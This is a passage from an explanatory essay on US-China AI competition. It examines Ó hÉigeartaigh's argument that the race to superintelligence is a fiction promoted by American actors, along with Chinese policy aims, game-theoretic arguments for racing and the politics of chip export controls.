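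The finding about privacy fits poorly with the 2020 paper, which argued that China took privacy seriously. The broader agreement is encouraging but easy to overstate. About two thirds of the documents were Chinese, and the researchers settled disagreements over the overlaps by discussion, without formally testing whether separate readers would label the passages the same way. The second Trump administration rescinded one of the most important American documents, Biden's executive order on AI. Two governments can also describe a risk in the same words but refuse to let each other check what they are doing about it.

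### Official talks between the US and China

By early 2025, official talks between the United States and China had produced much less than academic cooperation. Biden and Xi first discussed AI at a summit in 2023, the year both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 specifically to discuss AI. China also co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI at the United Nations, but did not join the governments' statement at that year's AI summit in Seoul. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI did sign the companies' commitments there.

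The nuclear agreement of November 2024 was the most concrete result of these contacts. It covered a decision that neither government had much reason to give to a machine and did not limit the development of more powerful AI. Meanwhile, the US kept restricting China's access to advanced chips. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the second Trump administration had continued some dialogue through Treasury channels but avoided the word "safety". In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an audience in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI.

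## The case that the US-China AI race is a fiction, 2025 to 2026

By the time Vance spoke in Paris, many people in Washington believed that the United States and China were racing to build the most powerful AI and that America had to win. Ó hÉigeartaigh disputed this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which Springer published the next year as a chapter in a book on AI. In 2018 he and Cave had warned that talk of a race could be dangerous whether or not the race existed. He now argued that the race, at least in its strong form, was largely an American invention.

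### The argument

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's first premise, that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win". The competitors also have to want the same prize. In the strong version of the story, that prize is a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, take the term from Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 set the threshold at "complete world domination". A country with the best AI might fall well short of that, selling more software and building better drones without being able to dictate to everyone else.

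People who expect such an advantage usually think it would come in stages. AI systems would take over AI research, so that a small lead quickly became a large one. The leader would then use its models to develop weapons or cyberattacks that could disable a rival's defences, perhaps even its nuclear forces. It could also order other countries to stop their own AI projects. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it "plausible" that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely and turn it into lasting global power, but he disputes the claim that China is trying to gain that advantage first.

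He found no support for that claim in China's public statements, or in the available evidence on its investment and on whether it was concentrating its resources. The published chapter, as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Many of its promoters stood to gain from investment, government favour or lighter regulation. He thought there was a real race to AGI, but that it was mainly between American companies. His last premise is the old worry that belief in a race with China could create one.

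Ó hÉigeartaigh treats competition between the US and China as real. He describes AI as strategically important even as a "normal" technology, and the relationship between the two countries as "a tense geopolitical contest". He also sees a danger in some officials expecting superintelligence while others consider it a fantasy. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if decision-makers within each country had held vastly different ideas of what a nuclear weapon could do.

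### Who promoted the race

One chapter could not provide enough evidence for the claim about American promoters. Ó hÉigeartaigh supplied more in *When the Chips are Down*, a preprint dated 28 April 2026 that he wrote with the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which cites news reports from as late as September 2026, still lists it as unpublished. Liu based much of a companion article in Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, on the preprint. The article draws on congressional testimony, company submissions to the government, advertisements, press reports and interviews with China specialists.

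In Liu's account, the story took hold in 2017, after China published the national AI plan whose English translations Ó hÉigeartaigh had examined in 2020. Technology companies soon used it to resist regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Defence contractors used it to ask for money. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the US on AI. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. These figures show that the companies had a motive, but not that warnings about China won them the contracts, since the Pentagon had other reasons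 to buy AI.

Under Biden, the aim shifted to containing China. A commission chaired by Eric Schmidt called in 2021 for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Liu says fear of a Chinese AGI was part of the reason, but also that this fear grew in the White House after ChatGPT's release a month later. The AGI race alone therefore can't explain the first controls.

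Trump's officials kept the language of a race but changed the policy. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined winning the race as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan called for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and more exports of American technology. OpenAI's submission to the government before the plan mentioned China more than 30 times and linked every proposal to it, including one to loosen copyright rules for training data. According to a New Yorker report that Liu cites, Sam Altman made a similar argument in 2017, when he told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

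The fight over California's SB 1047 is the clearest example of lobbying. The 2024 bill would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A testing requirement for American companies would probably do that only if the tests were slow enough to use up the American lead. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry.

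The AI Now Institute, which first flagged the race narrative in 2019, had also identified the technology industry and the American defence establishment as the narrative's loudest promoters. Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, cites a report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to present China as a technological threat. But politicians of both parties also repeated the narrative. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes two senators who were not selling AI, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell, on the need to beat China.

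Liu acknowledges that some people sincerely believe in the race and have legitimate concerns. The lobbying explanation fits Anthropic less well than OpenAI or Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the threat from China to argue for tighter export controls, while Nvidia and a trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft resisted them. But the controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Since both its interests and its stated beliefs favor tighter controls, it is impossible to tell from its lobbying which came first.

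The article also names people from Ó hÉigeartaigh's own field. Jason Matheny, one of the officials whose work led to the chip controls, had researched existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Ó hÉigeartaigh helped manage. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two think tanks that shaped the Biden administration's ideas. It also funded fellowships that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Liu discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder and supports the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. Hashim, one of the paper's authors, is Transformer's editor. The article criticises the foundation's influence, so this funding gives little reason to think Liu exaggerated it. But the field's role does complicate a story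 about industry lobbying, because some of the people who persuaded Washington that AGI could bring lasting dominance were trying to prevent a catastrophe.

A claim can be true even if the people making it profit from it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an influential 2024 essay urging America to beat China to superintelligence, and soon afterwards started a hedge fund that invested in chips, energy and data centres. Liu reported that the fund managed over $1.5 billion. It had reached $45 billion before it collapsed in July 2026, according to Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026). The fund gave Aschenbrenner a financial reason to promote the race, but people also invest in what they already believe. Finding out whether China is racing requires evidence about what China is doing.

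### What China is trying to do

Chinese policy documents mostly support Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. China's main AI blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on diffusion, the spread of AI applications through the economy, most urgently to increase growth and cope with an ageing population. The state planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a widely useful tool more than a rival to the human mind.

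Some evidence suggests the race may be real. China's latest five-year plan, from March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. Liu fairly reads the wording as cautious, but the goal does appear in a state document. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Amadori and colleagues also point to a Chinese commitment of 1 trillion yuan to AI and robotics, and to reports that Beijing warned its AI leaders against travelling to the US. The investment is compatible with either view, since robots are central to spreading AI through industry. The travel warning suggests that Beijing considers its researchers' knowledge worth protecting, though this could be true of any important technology.

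Liu's comparison of spending is weaker. Liu contrasts the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. This sets a Chinese start-up against the best-funded American one and leaves out what large Chinese companies like Alibaba spend on their own models.

Low spending may also reflect a shortage of chips. David Feith, who supports export controls, cites an estimate that American production in 2026 would equal about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, against 62,000 to 160,000 from China's Huawei. On those figures, the American total is at least 43 times as large. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips the main constraint on their ambitions. A company that can't buy the chips for a huge training run will turn to efficiency and applications, even if it would have preferred the training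 run. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that diffusion suits China's strengths, including its strong industrial base and plentiful data from particular sectors. These strengths explain why China might choose diffusion, but that choice could change if chips became plentiful.

How the government uses the chips it has is a better test. A state that badly wanted AGI but had few chips would have a strong reason to pool them in one project, and according to Liu, Beijing has made no concerted move to do so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that researchers still move between countries and that many leading models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. A government in a desperate race would probably stop both. A secret project could go undetected, but one large enough to compete with American companies would need a great many chips, which are hard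 to hide.

The evidence therefore favours the view that the Chinese state isn't racing to superintelligence, but it doesn't rule out that Chinese companies are trying to build it. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes the technology analyst Dan Wang, who judged at the end of 2025 that Chinese models were behind American ones "but not by years".

### The case for racing

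The case for racing also depends less on China's present aims than *The Most Dangerous Fiction* suggests. Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilised for AGI, and expected it to be a formidable competitor once it did. On this view, waiting for proof that China is racing would mean starting too late. If AI began to improve itself rapidly, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Aschenbrenner thought the losing side might lose its freedom permanently, and wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake."

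Aschenbrenner also used safety as an argument for speed. He argued that a country far ahead could slow down at the dangerous moment and use some of its lead to make superintelligence safe, while two countries in a close race could not. Amodei similarly hoped that democracies would scale up quickly, restrict their rivals' access to chips, and then offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for giving up the contest. In his most optimistic version, the result was an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Cold War ended.

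Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote this reasoning out as a game between two countries, each of which can race or hold back. They then changed the payoffs to reflect their objections. Only the order of the payoffs is meaningful.

| Outcome for one country | As supporters of racing see it | As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it |
|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
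| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

The first version is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race because haste makes war and loss of control more likely. They also lower the payoff for racing alone because coming first may not bring dominance, so racing alone is no better than mutual restraint.

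Their revision doesn't remove the incentive to race, though. A country that expects its rival to race still gets a payoff of 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Its best choice now depends on what it believes its rival will do, and a false belief that China is racing could start a race that neither country wants. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence about Chinese aims is most valuable for testing that belief. The argument for restraint is even stronger if losing control of AI would be worse than losing to China, a possibility that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention but don't include in their payoffs.

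The other crux is how much a country would gain by coming first. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that AI has no finish line because knowledge leaks. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. But the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which the companies could use to train their own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that current security can't stop a determined state from stealing a model outright.

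Four months might be long enough, however, if AI were improving itself as fast as Aschenbrenner expected. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it will improve that quickly, because progress usually brings diminishing returns and would eventually run into shortages of hardware and electricity. They accept that leads in some technologies, including the machines that print the most advanced chips, have lasted for decades. The Lowy Institute's article compares AI with the atomic bomb. It mattered a great deal who built the bomb first during the Second World War, but coming second or third made less difference in the Cold War. Chinese policy documents can't settle which of these situations AI will resemble, because that is a forecast.

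Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead allows time for safety has a more practical weakness, because it requires the leader to slow down when it matters. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that the Trump administration has sought dominance in AI while showing little concern for whether superintelligence would be safe. The leader might also find it hard to tell whether a secretive rival was far enough behind.

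### Chip controls and the risk of starting a race

The Trump administration has repeatedly loosened chip controls and allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. American leaders would be unlikely to allow this if they believed that the first country to build superintelligence would rule the world. Trump still insists that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". For officials like Krishnan and Sacks, winning means selling American technology to the world. Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism of the race to superintelligence doesn't apply to this contest over markets, which is real. Zhang (2026), an Australian researcher on relations with China, thinks the two countries can't avoid competing for markets.

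Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, write that Washington's former consensus on restricting chips has broken down into a dispute between Congress, the White House and the chip industry. Feith argues that recent American policy has been inadequate to preserve the country's lead in chips.

A serious argument for the export controls doesn't rely on a race to superintelligence. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) cites reports that the controls left Chinese chipmakers short of equipment and able to produce only limited numbers of usable chips, which an American official might want for ordinary military reasons. But the controls, which are meant to keep China from catching up, may also give it more reason to try. Sun (2026) argues in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that tighter controls strengthen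 the incentives behind China's pursuit of AI by deepening the shortage that drives it.

Some of the harm that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Cave could only conjecture about in 2018 is now visible in official statements. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, has ordered the military to integrate AI quickly and said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". There is less evidence that American talk of a race has changed Chinese aims. China's AI+ Initiative still stressed diffusion after years of American chip controls and race rhetoric, so the talk of a race had not become self-fulfilling by then.

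The effect on debate inside China may come sooner. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, and Chinese advocates of safety surely face domestic obstacles too. But they are the people whose influence would be most useful if Beijing ever had to decide whether to race.
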